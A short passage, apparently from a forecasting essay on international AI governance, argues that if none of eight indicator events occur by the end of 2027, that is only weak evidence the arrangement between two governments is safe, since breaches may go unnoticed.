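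If none of the eight has happened by the end of 2027, talks will have continued, neither government will have publicly used new powers over its developers, and the scenario will have lasted another year. That would be weak evidence that the arrangement is safe, because breaches can go unnoticed and the leaders may not have promised anything a company could break.
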